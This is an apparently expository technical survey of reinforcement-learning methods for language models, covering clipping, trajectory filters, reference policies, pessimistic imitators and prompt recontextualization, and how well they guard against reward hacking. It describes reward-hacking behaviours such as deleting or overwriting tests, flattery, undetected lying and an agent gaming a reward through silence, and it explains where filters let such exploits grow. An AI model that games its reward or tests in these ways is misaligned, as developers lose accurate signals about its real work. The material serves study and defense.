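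The policy that generates the samples and the policy being trained differ for several reasons. Developers usually split a large batch into parts and update the model on each, so by the time the model trains on the later parts, it has changed from the version that generated them. Many systems also keep generating samples while training continues. Even with identical parameters, the software that generates the samples rounds numbers differently from the training software. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token and greatly change its probability.

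### From TRPO to PPO's clipping

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the method known as TRPO, turned this problem into a rule for choosing updates. Its main theorem is

true expected reward ≥ estimated reward − C × largest KL divergence at any step

where C is a constant. If each update maximizes the right-hand side, the true expected reward can never fall. TRPO approximates this rule with a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty, because a limit allows larger updates. The region within the limit is the trust region. "Reward" here means the proxy reward, so a perfect guarantee of this kind would apply equally to a model that is getting better at exploiting a flawed test.

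Enforcing TRPO's limit requires second-order information about how the policy changes, which is hard to obtain for a large model. PPO replaces it with a test on each sampled token. It computes the token's ratio ρ and drops the token from the update in two cases:

- The advantage is positive and ρ is above 1 + ε.
- The advantage is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε.

With the usual ε of 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt once it is 20% higher than when the batch was sampled, and stops lowering the probability of a token from a failed attempt once it is 20% lower. All other tokens stay in the update, including those whose probability has moved in the wrong direction, because the update would move it back. The capped acceptance rule from rejection sampling, by contrast, ignores the sign of the advantage.

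PPO's mask removes the incentive to move further from the sampling policy, but it does not undo changes already made. It also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1 apart from differences between the sampling and training software.

### What the mask does to rare tokens

A limit on the ratio allows common tokens to gain much more probability than rare ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can reach 0.6 before the mask applies, but a token with probability 0.0001 can reach only 0.00012. DAPO's "Clip-Higher" raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, so that rare tokens can gain more probability. The rare token in this example can then reach 0.000128.

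*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far outside PPO's range, but only about 1% of the probability has moved. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the probability has moved, but the ratio is 0.81 and PPO accepts it. The paper's method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's rule on the sign of the advantage but replaces the ratio test with a limit on how much probability has moved. The simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, and another also tracks the 20 most probable tokens.

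Relaxing the clipping limits for unlikely tokens helps exploration. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the tokens that clipping removed mostly had probabilities below 0.15 and often came where the model had many plausible continuations. Removing the limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made learning substantially faster. Most of the early speedup came from relaxing the lower limit, contrary to the intuition behind Clip-Higher, but relaxing it alone eventually reduced variety. Relaxing both limits worked best.

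The same change weakens any protection against rare exploits. With an illustrative limit of 0.1 on the change in probability, a token could rise from 0.0001 to about 0.1 within one batch, a thousandfold increase, before DPPO masked it. PPO would stop reinforcing it at 0.00012. PPO's stricter treatment of rare tokens slows exploits and discoveries by the same amount when they depend on equally rare tokens.

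Qi and colleagues also traced the cause of training instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. Without a trust region, training collapsed even at a very low learning rate. They then stabilized it by blocking only the updates where a token from a failed attempt had lost more than 0.5 in probability, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. A successful reward hack has a positive advantage, so this mask would never block it.

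*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the limit by position, because a change to an early token affects everything the model writes afterward. It sets tighter limits for early tokens and allows less change to later tokens if the text so far has already drifted. The method had the best average scores on three years of AIME problems among those compared.

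### Trust Region Masking

Masking one token leaves the rest of the trajectory in the update, even though the masked token influenced what came next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore reject the whole trajectory if any position in it violates the limit:

1. While generating a trajectory, the software stores the rollout policy's scores for every possible token at each position.
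2. The current model computes its own scores for the same positions, as it must do anyway for training.
3. The code calculates the KL divergence between the two distributions at each position, over the full vocabulary.
4. It keeps the trajectory if the largest of these divergences is at most δ, and otherwise rejects it.
5. It adds up the gradients of the accepted trajectories and divides by the size of the original batch.

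A rejected trajectory contributes zero gradient but still counts in the batch size. If the code rejects 30 of 100 trajectories, it divides the sum over the other 70 by 100, so the update gets smaller and no surviving trajectory gains weight.

Li and colleagues also derived tighter versions of TRPO's guarantee. Take a response of 4,096 tokens, a largest divergence of 0.0001 nats at any position, and a reward between 0 and 1. The classical bound on the error in the estimated gain is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or 1,677, which is useless. If the divergence over the whole response is 0.01 nats, one of the new bounds gives

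2 × 4,096 × √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 8.2

and measuring the change in probability directly brings this down to 4.1. Although this is a 409-fold improvement, the estimated gain would have to exceed 4.1 to certify an update, when no real gain can exceed 1. The first formula falls below 1 if both divergences are ten times smaller.

The guarantee also requires the limit to hold in every context the policy could reach, in which case the mask would have nothing to reject. When the mask does reject trajectories, the bound no longer applies, and the mask helps by removing unreliable gradients. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating an acceptance rate below 70% as a warning.

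In the paper's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained stably on mathematics with δ = 0.05, while PPO's clipping made the mismatch between the two pieces of software worse. This δ is 500 times larger than the one in the calculation above, so the bound does not guarantee this stability. A looser limit of 0.1 failed on its own, as did a loose limit on the average divergence, but training worked with both limits.

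### One number for a whole trajectory

A filter on whole trajectories has to combine thousands of token ratios into one number. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) lists the ways to do this in verl, an open-source training library, with typical limits for most of them. We can compare them on two invented trajectories of 1,000 tokens each. In the first, every token has a ratio of 1.01. In the second, one token has a ratio of 1,000 and the rest have a ratio of 1.

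| Statistic | Typical limits in verl | 1.01 at every token | One token at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the ratios | At most 2 to 10 | 21,000: reject | 1,000: reject |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 0.999 to 1.001 | 1.010: reject | 1.007: reject |
| Largest ratio | None listed | 1.01 | 1,000 |
| Sum of ½ (ln ρ)² | At most 2.5 to 4 | 0.05: keep | 23.9: reject |
| Mean of ½ (ln ρ)² | At most 2 to 2.5 | 0.00005: keep | 0.024: keep |
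| Mean of ρ − 1 − ln ρ | At most 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.00005: keep | 0.99: reject |

The product is more extreme for the first trajectory, although no single step was unusual. Li calls this bias against long trajectories the length trap, and it also affected the capped acceptance rule.

The geometric mean corrects for length by taking the T-th root of the product, but this also dilutes the effect of any single decision. If the second trajectory had 10,000 tokens, its geometric mean would be 1.0007, which is inside even the narrow band of 0.999 to 1.001. A long coding session with one highly improbable decision to overwrite the tests could therefore pass the filter.

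The largest ratio catches that decision at any length. But longer trajectories have more chances to exceed a limit on the maximum, so this statistic also penalizes length. Trust Region Masking uses the largest divergence instead of the largest ratio, and the two can differ greatly for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.001 and all others shrink in proportion, its ratio is 1,000 but the divergence is 0.001 nats. This change alone would not cause a rejection under a divergence limit of 0.05.

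*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier runs in which the narrow geometric band, with limits of 0.999 and 1.001, rejected up to 99% of the data and training collapsed. The filter rejects a sequence for an average difference of just over 0.1% per token, and stale samples or different software can easily cause a difference that large.

### Averages that do not cancel

Another weakness of the geometric mean is that increases and decreases in token probability cancel. If one token has become ten times more probable and another ten times less probable, their ratios are 10 and 0.1, and the geometric mean is 1. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by taking the absolute value of each log ratio before averaging, so both tokens count as tenfold changes. It rejects the response if the exponential of that average exceeds a limit such as 1.02.

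The limit also restricts the share of tokens whose probabilities can change a lot. At 1.02, at most 8.9% of the tokens in an accepted response can have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.28, DAPO's clipping range. In one batch of 1,024 responses, the geometric-mean filter with a limit of 1.005 accepted 355. CARM with a limit of 1.02 accepted 161, including 160 that the geometric-mean filter also accepted.

The table shows average accuracy after training with each filter. The mathematics average covers three years of AIME and a harder set called BeyondAIME, and the code average covers four benchmarks.

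| Filter added to GRPO | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 9B model | Code, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| IcePop (filters tokens) | 36.9% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
| Trust Region Masking | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Geometric mean | 61.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| CARM | 63.5% | 70.4% | 68.3% |

The filters that mask whole responses beat unfiltered GRPO in every column. In the mathematics runs, CARM and the geometric mean each masked slightly more than half of the responses, so discarding half the data did not prevent learning. A filter's selection criterion matters more than the number of responses it removes. Trust Region Masking rejected more responses than CARM and had lower accuracy.

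FlashREINFORCE also averages terms that cannot cancel each other, but they measure changes in probability instead of ratios. For each sampled token, it computes the KL divergence between the old and new policies, treating the outcome as either "this token" or "any other token". It rejects the trajectory if the average exceeds δ, which Hu and colleagues set between 0.001 and 0.01 in most experiments. The average has the same scale for short and long trajectories, although it again dilutes the effect of a single extreme token.

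Hu and colleagues tested this gate on attempts that were about four updates old. After roughly 5,900 updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.7% on AIME problems with the gate and 30.6% without it. They also compared rejecting whole trajectories with masking individual tokens at the same limit. The run that rejected whole trajectories stayed stable through 2,160 updates. In the run that masked tokens, accuracy on another math competition fell from 51.9% to 26.3% by update 1,237, and the training reward fell almost to zero. The gate can be useful even when it rejects few trajectories. In another stable run of 4,000 updates, it rejected only 0.13% of them.

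### Which attempts the filter may reject

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a mask that rejects only failed attempts. The mask drops a trajectory if its advantage is negative and the average log ratio shows that the current policy has moved too far from the rollout policy. The stated rationale is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while failures from a very different policy can mislead it. The paper reports that the mask improved stability in some otherwise unstable settings.

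This mask is a poor defense against reward hacking because a successful hack has a positive advantage, so the mask always keeps it, however improbable it is. Limiting the mask to negative advantages may also reduce accuracy. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this with CARM, the 9-billion-parameter model's score fell from 75.6% to 60.3% on AIME and from 50.6% to 42.2% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

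Another recent method rejects the most probable trajectories instead of the least probable. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case where developers make exactly one update per batch. Every importance ratio is then 1, so PPO's clipping never takes effect. In the paper's test on an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, and the policy ended up far from its starting point. A KL penalty of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse.

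Their remedy, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), needs only the current policy. It rejects a trajectory if its average log probability per token is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. The reason is that moving a token's probability p by a small amount d costs at least

d² / (2p(1 − p))

nats of divergence. The same small change costs about 25 times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. The formula gives an equally high cost at p = 0.01, but very improbable trajectories were uncommon in their experiments, and rejecting those as well brought no benefit.

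LGPO stayed stable where GRPO collapsed. In ordinary training with several updates per batch, it matched GRPO's accuracy and cut the time per pass through the data from 3.37 hours to 2.85. Rejecting the same share of trajectories at random led to collapse within 100 updates, so it mattered that LGPO rejected the likely ones. For reward hacking, LGPO does nearly the opposite of filtering out improbable behavior. It lets a rare exploit through and stops reinforcing it only once the model produces it with high confidence.

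### Why none of this limits total drift

Suppose a behavior depends on one token, and each batch raises that token's probability by a factor of 1.2, the most that PPO's usual limit is meant to allow. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the ratio starts again at 1. From 0.0001, the behavior reaches

0.0001 × 1.2³⁸ = 0.102

after 38 updates. With DAPO's limit of 1.28, it takes 28. If the samples are four updates old and the same limit of 1.2 applies across those four, it takes about 152, still a small part of a run with thousands of updates.

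A limit on KL divergence would not reveal the problem either. The largest step in this sequence, from 0.085 to 0.102, has a divergence of 0.0017 nats, about one thirtieth of the limit in Li and colleagues' experiments. Yet the final policy is 0.61 nats from the original, and the behavior is about a thousand times more probable. Each update was small, and the filter's reference policy moved along with the behavior.

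The probability of a behavior can grow much faster if the behavior takes several tokens. PPO applies its limit to each token separately, so a 20-token exploit could become 1.2²⁰, or 38, times more probable within one batch. Two such batches would raise its probability from 0.0001 to 0.15. Limiting the product of the token ratios over the whole trajectory prevents this, but even with a limit of 2, the probability can grow a thousandfold in ten batches.

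Some training recipes also update the reference policy in the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaced it with the latest policy so that the model could explore further. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, so measuring the accumulated change requires a comparison with a fixed reference.

### Is there any measured effect on hacking?

These filters target instability, and none of the experiments described here counted reward hacks. The experiments measured accuracy, training reward, variety and the mismatch between policies, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers. An improvement on held-out benchmarks, such as CARM's on code, shows that the model learned real skills, but not what fraction of the passing attempts during training were hacks.

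Qi and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained chat models with a learned reward model. DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO, and one of the resulting models won 80.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The higher reward could come from better answers or from exploiting the reward model more successfully. The win rate is evidence for better answers, but Liu and colleagues found in experiments that a hack can also get high scores from a separate judge.

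Some indirect evidence suggests that clipping does not prevent hacking. Moya and colleagues' digit-replacing model came to rely on its hack under GRPO, whose standard form includes PPO's clipping. But the model had already seen demonstrations, so the hack did not have to grow from a very low probability.

For a rare hack, the main benefit of these filters may be that they slow its growth, giving developers more time to notice it. At a factor of 1.2 per update, the behavior in the earlier calculation reaches about 1% after 25 updates, when a batch of 1,000 samples would contain about ten examples. It reaches 10% after another 13 updates. Developers who inspect their samples could notice it in between, but the filter would keep allowing it to grow.

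## Choosing the reference policy

A likelihood filter can exclude only trajectories that are improbable under its reference policy. In the coding example, a cap of 100 on the probability ratio limits the rare exploit but not the common shortcut, because the reference produces the shortcut 2% of the time.

A different reference could restrict the shortcut. If the shortcut's probability under the reference were 0.0002 instead of 0.02, and the other passing responses kept their probabilities, the reference's hack share would fall from 16.6% to 0.3%. With pass-or-fail scores, ideal filtered behavior cloning and the optimum under a KL penalty both preserve the reference's hack share, so theirs would also be 0.3%. The usual reference, the model from the previous training stage, may already have learned some hacks, so developers have reason to look for a better one.

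### An imitator of trusted people

The ideal reference might be a group of people who never cheat. Developers can't look up the probability that these people would write a given program, so they would have to train a model to imitate the people's recorded work and use the model's probabilities instead. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to such an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people.

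Suppose the people never delete a failing test, and the imitator matches them except that it deletes one with a probability of 0.1%. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, since the divergence of the people from the imitator is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do. The two small divergences don't limit the third because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third.

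Training an imitator on recorded behavior minimizes KL(people ‖ imitator). In this direction, the divergence heavily penalizes the imitator for missing something the people do but barely penalizes it for adding something they never do. Reinforcement learning can then exploit those additions. In this example, a policy that deletes the test every time has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator.

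### Why simple acts stay possible

A better imitator would give the unwanted act a lower probability, but in an unfamiliar situation it would have no evidence to rule the act out. Cohen and colleagues made this precise for an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction. Its prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could describe the people's behavior. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes the people's actions.

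Now take an agent that maximizes a flawed reward, and an event E that has never happened before. The proof goes as follows:

1. For every program that describes the people, write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a policy with near-maximal reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
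3. Because E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions so far. No amount of past data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Together, the switching programs therefore hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight when E happens. From then on, the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times its probability under the high-reward policy.

By step 4, the log of the probability ratio never exceeds Δ × ln 2, so the KL divergence doesn't either. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the agent can pursue its reward for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats, even if the people would never behave that way.

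Δ is a small constant plus the total length of the shortest programs for three tasks: computing the reward, recognizing E, and computing a number needed to search for a high-reward policy. The first two programs can be very short. Cohen and colleagues find the length of the third harder to interpret, though any simple pattern in how well the imitator predicts would shorten it. The bound does not grow with the number of steps the agent has left.

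More training data helps surprisingly little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened gets more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step one billion is unprecedented when it happens, but takes very few bits to describe. The agent can also wait for such an event without using any of its divergence budget by copying the imitator until then.

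Limiting the total probability moved, as DPPO does for single tokens, would be a worse way to constrain the agent. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, only the actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference copies the people perfectly. With a limit of 0.1, the agent could use its best hack 10% of the time, although the people would never use it.

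A hard cap on the ratio of the agent's probability to the imitator's, applied to the agent's whole remaining history, limits the switch better than a KL budget does. If the imitator switches with a probability of one in a million, a cap of 100 limits the agent's probability to one in 10,000, whereas a KL budget of 13.9 nats lets the agent switch every time.

### The silent teacher

Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They set up a conversation in which a reinforcement-learning agent chose a teacher's words and the unmodified base version of Mixtral-8x7B wrote a student's replies. A small classifier scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The same unmodified model was also the reference policy for the teacher.

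An ordinary KL penalty was difficult to tune because the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed divergence budget for each 256-token conversation, and tested budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, or 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. After those, the reference model predicted more empty turns, so continuing added little divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of it on the same strategy but could not always make it work.

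GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model against 20-nat agent | Unmodified, 88.7% | Unmodified, 96.0% |
| Unmodified model against 10-nat agent | Unmodified, 84.7% | Unmodified, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

If a policy always produces the same trajectory and its divergence from the reference policy is 10 nats, the reference policy gives that trajectory a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a guess about the data, but a reasonable one. If it is right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the data than from the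 model that imitates them.

They also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. This did not make the teacher behave more normally. Silences were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long trajectory is close to the reference.

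The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with little penalty. The theorem also requires that policies with near-maximal reward are usually simple. The experiment does not show this, because silence just happened to be both simple and well rewarded here.

### An imitator that asks for help

The imitator in the theorem averages over its hypotheses, so one odd hypothesis is enough to give an act some probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed a pessimistic imitator that takes the minimum instead:

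1. Rank the hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

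Suppose three hypotheses remain, with equal weight.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.883 | 0.80 |
| Read the error log | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.113 | 0.04 |
| Delete the test | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.16 |

The averaging imitator deletes the test once in 300 attempts. The pessimistic one never does, but it asks for help 16% of the time.

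The guarantee holds because the imitator gives each action the minimum probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it. If the true description of the demonstrator is among the kept hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never choose, so a policy with finite divergence from the imitator can't take that action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true description is never dropped, provided α is less than δ times that description's starting weight.

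The requests for help also become rarer. The sum of the cubes of the request probabilities over all time is finite, so the probability itself must approach zero. In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client would quit after enough unsuitable recommendations. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. That is about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps per run that called for a recommendation.

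Nobody knows how to compute a pessimistic imitator for a language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the kept hypotheses. In the 2024 paper, however, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis. If all the models share a mistake, their minimum has it too. An agent held close to the pessimistic imitator may also have no permitted action and need a person to take over.

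The rule would also discard many discoveries, because a novel solution gets a probability of zero if even one kept hypothesis rules it out. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation, and expect the method to allow decent superhuman performance without catastrophe but not the best possible performance.

### The reward model's own training data

The reward model's training data can also serve as the reference. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. Its scores are least reliable for responses unlike any in those pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes discouraging tokens that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data.

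They first checked whether very unlikely tokens signal unreliable scores. In one training run, the reward model agreed 75.9% of the time with a larger "gold" model about which of two responses was better when the new response contained only likely tokens. When it contained at least one very unlikely token, agreement dropped to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In two repeat runs, agreement dropped from 71.6% to 62.3% and from 74.8% to 59.0%.

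Likelihood filtering is therefore easier to justify with a reward model than with a test suite. A reward model's score for an unfamiliar response contains little information, so ignoring it loses little. But a good test suite can check an unusual program about as well as an ordinary one, so ignoring its result may lose a real discovery.

The method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), needs little extra machinery. The reward model keeps its original output for predicting the next token, alongside the new output that scores responses, and trains on both tasks. During reinforcement learning, a token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is 0.0001 or less. BSPO then uses the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict the reward a partial response will eventually earn:

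- After a supported token, the critic learns from the reward as usual.
- After an unsupported token, the critic learns to predict −15, which is lower than any real reward in the experiments.

PPO compares these predictions to decide which tokens to reinforce, so an unsupported token tends to look like a mistake even if the finished response scores well. The training code does not discard the trajectory. Dai and colleagues proved that an idealized version of BSPO improves steadily until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The penalty does not change how such policies rank against each other. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages familiar responses whose probability has risen.

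In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained against reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising in all three settings. With most of the alternatives, including ordinary PPO and groups of four reward models, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to get worse, so distance from the starting policy is evidently a poor guide to where a reward model can be trusted.

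A further test used GPT-4o in place of human judges. It compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model.

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The cutoff matters only a little. Values from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked well, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. A cutoff that is too high rejects ordinary tokens, and one that is too low lets unfamiliar ones through. The cutoff applies to each token separately, which avoids most of the bias against long responses.

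BSPO does not address flaws that the reward model learned from its training data. If people consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, confident wrong answers would be well supported by that data and score highly. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response. The method also has no obvious counterpart for tasks graded by a verifier, since a test suite has no training data to compare responses with.

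### A reference refreshed during training

Some recipes replace the reference in the KL penalty with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(R/β) and rescales them, so after k rounds the best policy is

π_k(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × exp(k × R(x)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of β/k. In the coding example where the rare exploit scored 1.5, one round with β = 0.5 gave a hack share of 16.7%. Ten such rounds are equivalent to β = 0.05, which gave 96%.

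Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better in practice than this calculation suggests. In their first experiments, they trained models to summarize Reddit posts using a learned reward model, replaced the reference policy every 200 steps, and scored the results with a separate gold model. In a second set, the models followed general instructions and GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to a reference response, with β tuned separately for each method.

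| Task | Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets merely act as a weaker penalty by comparing a run with β = 0.3 and resets to a run at a constant β of 0.06. After about 1,200 steps, when the theory predicts the two should match, their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No constant β matched the resets on this task. Lowering β on a schedule of β/k while keeping the original reference helped, but still did worse than resets.

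The formula describes only where training would end up if every round reached its optimum, so the difference must come from the path training takes. To explain it, Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that similar responses should have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error. Late in each round, after the reward had leveled off, the policy gradient shrank and the policy moved to flatter regions of the proxy reward, where the reward model was more accurate, and the next round started from there.

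The evidence for this is partly correlational, and the proof assumes continuous actions, although words are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also suggest that the reset penalty helps by keeping the policy near the good region it has just found. But if small gradients are what matters, penalizing large ones directly should also work. Gradient regularization does this, and it reached 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% on the three instruction-following tests, better than either column in the table. It computes the gradient a second time after a tiny trial step. In one setup, this raised the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

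Resets improved results on one task, but they do not make the reference better at excluding hacks, and they do not limit total drift.

### The same model under another prompt

The references above have different parameters from the current policy, but a developer can also get a second policy from the same parameters by changing the prompt. Semi-on-policy reinforcement learning adds an instruction such as "do not exploit flaws in the tests" when the model generates its attempts, then removes it before the update. The update makes the selected attempts more probable under the ordinary prompt.

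This acts as an implicit filter, because training cannot reinforce a hack that the instructed model does not produce. Suppose that in the coding example the instruction makes both hacks ten times rarer and does not change how often the correct solutions appear. The hack share among passing attempts then falls from 16.6% to 2.0%. The common shortcut becomes rarer and the novel solution stays available, which no filter using the original reference could achieve. The method works only if the model can tell that the shortcut is a hack and follows the instruction.

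Recontextualization is a broader version, in which the prompt used for the update can be more permissive than the usual one. For example, the model generates answers after an instruction to be honest and then trains on them as if the instruction had been to lie. The hope is that it learns to behave well even where the prompt allows bad behavior. *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming*, an online post from a group of alignment researchers, reports tests in four settings:

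| Setting | Flaw in the training score | Result of recontextualization |
|---|---|---|
| General tasks, GPT-4.1-mini | Scored on simple metrics such as keywords | Less gaming than before training |
| Short Python problems, GPT-4.1-mini | One of three visible tests was always wrong | Less special-casing of the wrong test |
| Emails, Llama-3.1-8B | Lie detector missed 30% of lies | Less deception and higher true reward |
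| Chat, Qwen3-8B-Base | Rewarded flattery as well as quality | Similar quality with less flattery |

In the first setting, the model generated 50 responses per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. Using the same prompt for generation and training increased gaming, even when that prompt discouraged it, so the contrast between the two prompts was important. A general invitation to overfit the evaluation criteria worked better as the training prompt than a description of the specific exploit. Developers may therefore not have to predict each hack.

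The lie-detector experiment is the closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, since it used GRPO. The reward model ranked undetected lies above the truth and detected lies below it. In one variant, the model was prompted to be honest during generation, but the update used the neutral prompt, which is semi-on-policy training. This variant achieved a higher true reward than standard training with any single prompt, including the honest one, or with a stronger KL penalty.

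However, the researchers later found another cause for this result. Changing the prompt between generation and training pushed many probability ratios outside GRPO's clipping limits, so many responses contributed nothing to the update. Random prompts worked about as well, and so did standard training with artificially distorted ratios. The improvement in this setting may therefore have come mostly from weaker training rather than the meaning of the instructions. This problem does not arise in the other settings, which used supervised training on selected responses.

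Recontextualization can do worse than standard training when the score is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, standard training reduced deception by itself and did slightly better than recontextualization. Recontextualized models also tended to follow instructions less well, by about 2% on one benchmark in the chat setting. This is unsurprising when a model is trained on mostly honest responses to an instruction to lie.

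Swapping the prompts in the wrong direction makes hacking worse. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers generated responses with a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every response that hacked, and trained on the rest without that prompt. The model became more likely to hack, which they attribute to reasoning about hacks in the remaining responses. Semi-on-policy training raises a related worry. If a model hacks despite an instruction not to, its response may include reasoning about disobeying that instruction, and the update would reinforce that reasoning under the ordinary prompt.

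### The ratio between two prompts

Changing the prompt during generation makes hacks rarer, but any hack that still appears and passes the verifier gets the full reward. A developer could also score each finished trajectory under two prompts, one forbidding exploits and one allowing them, and reject it if

π(trajectory | exploits forbidden) / π(trajectory | exploits allowed)

is too low. The ratio measures how strongly the trajectory suggests that the model had permission to cheat. Here are some invented probabilities for the four passing responses.

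| Response | Exploits forbidden | Exploits allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct solution | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.38 |
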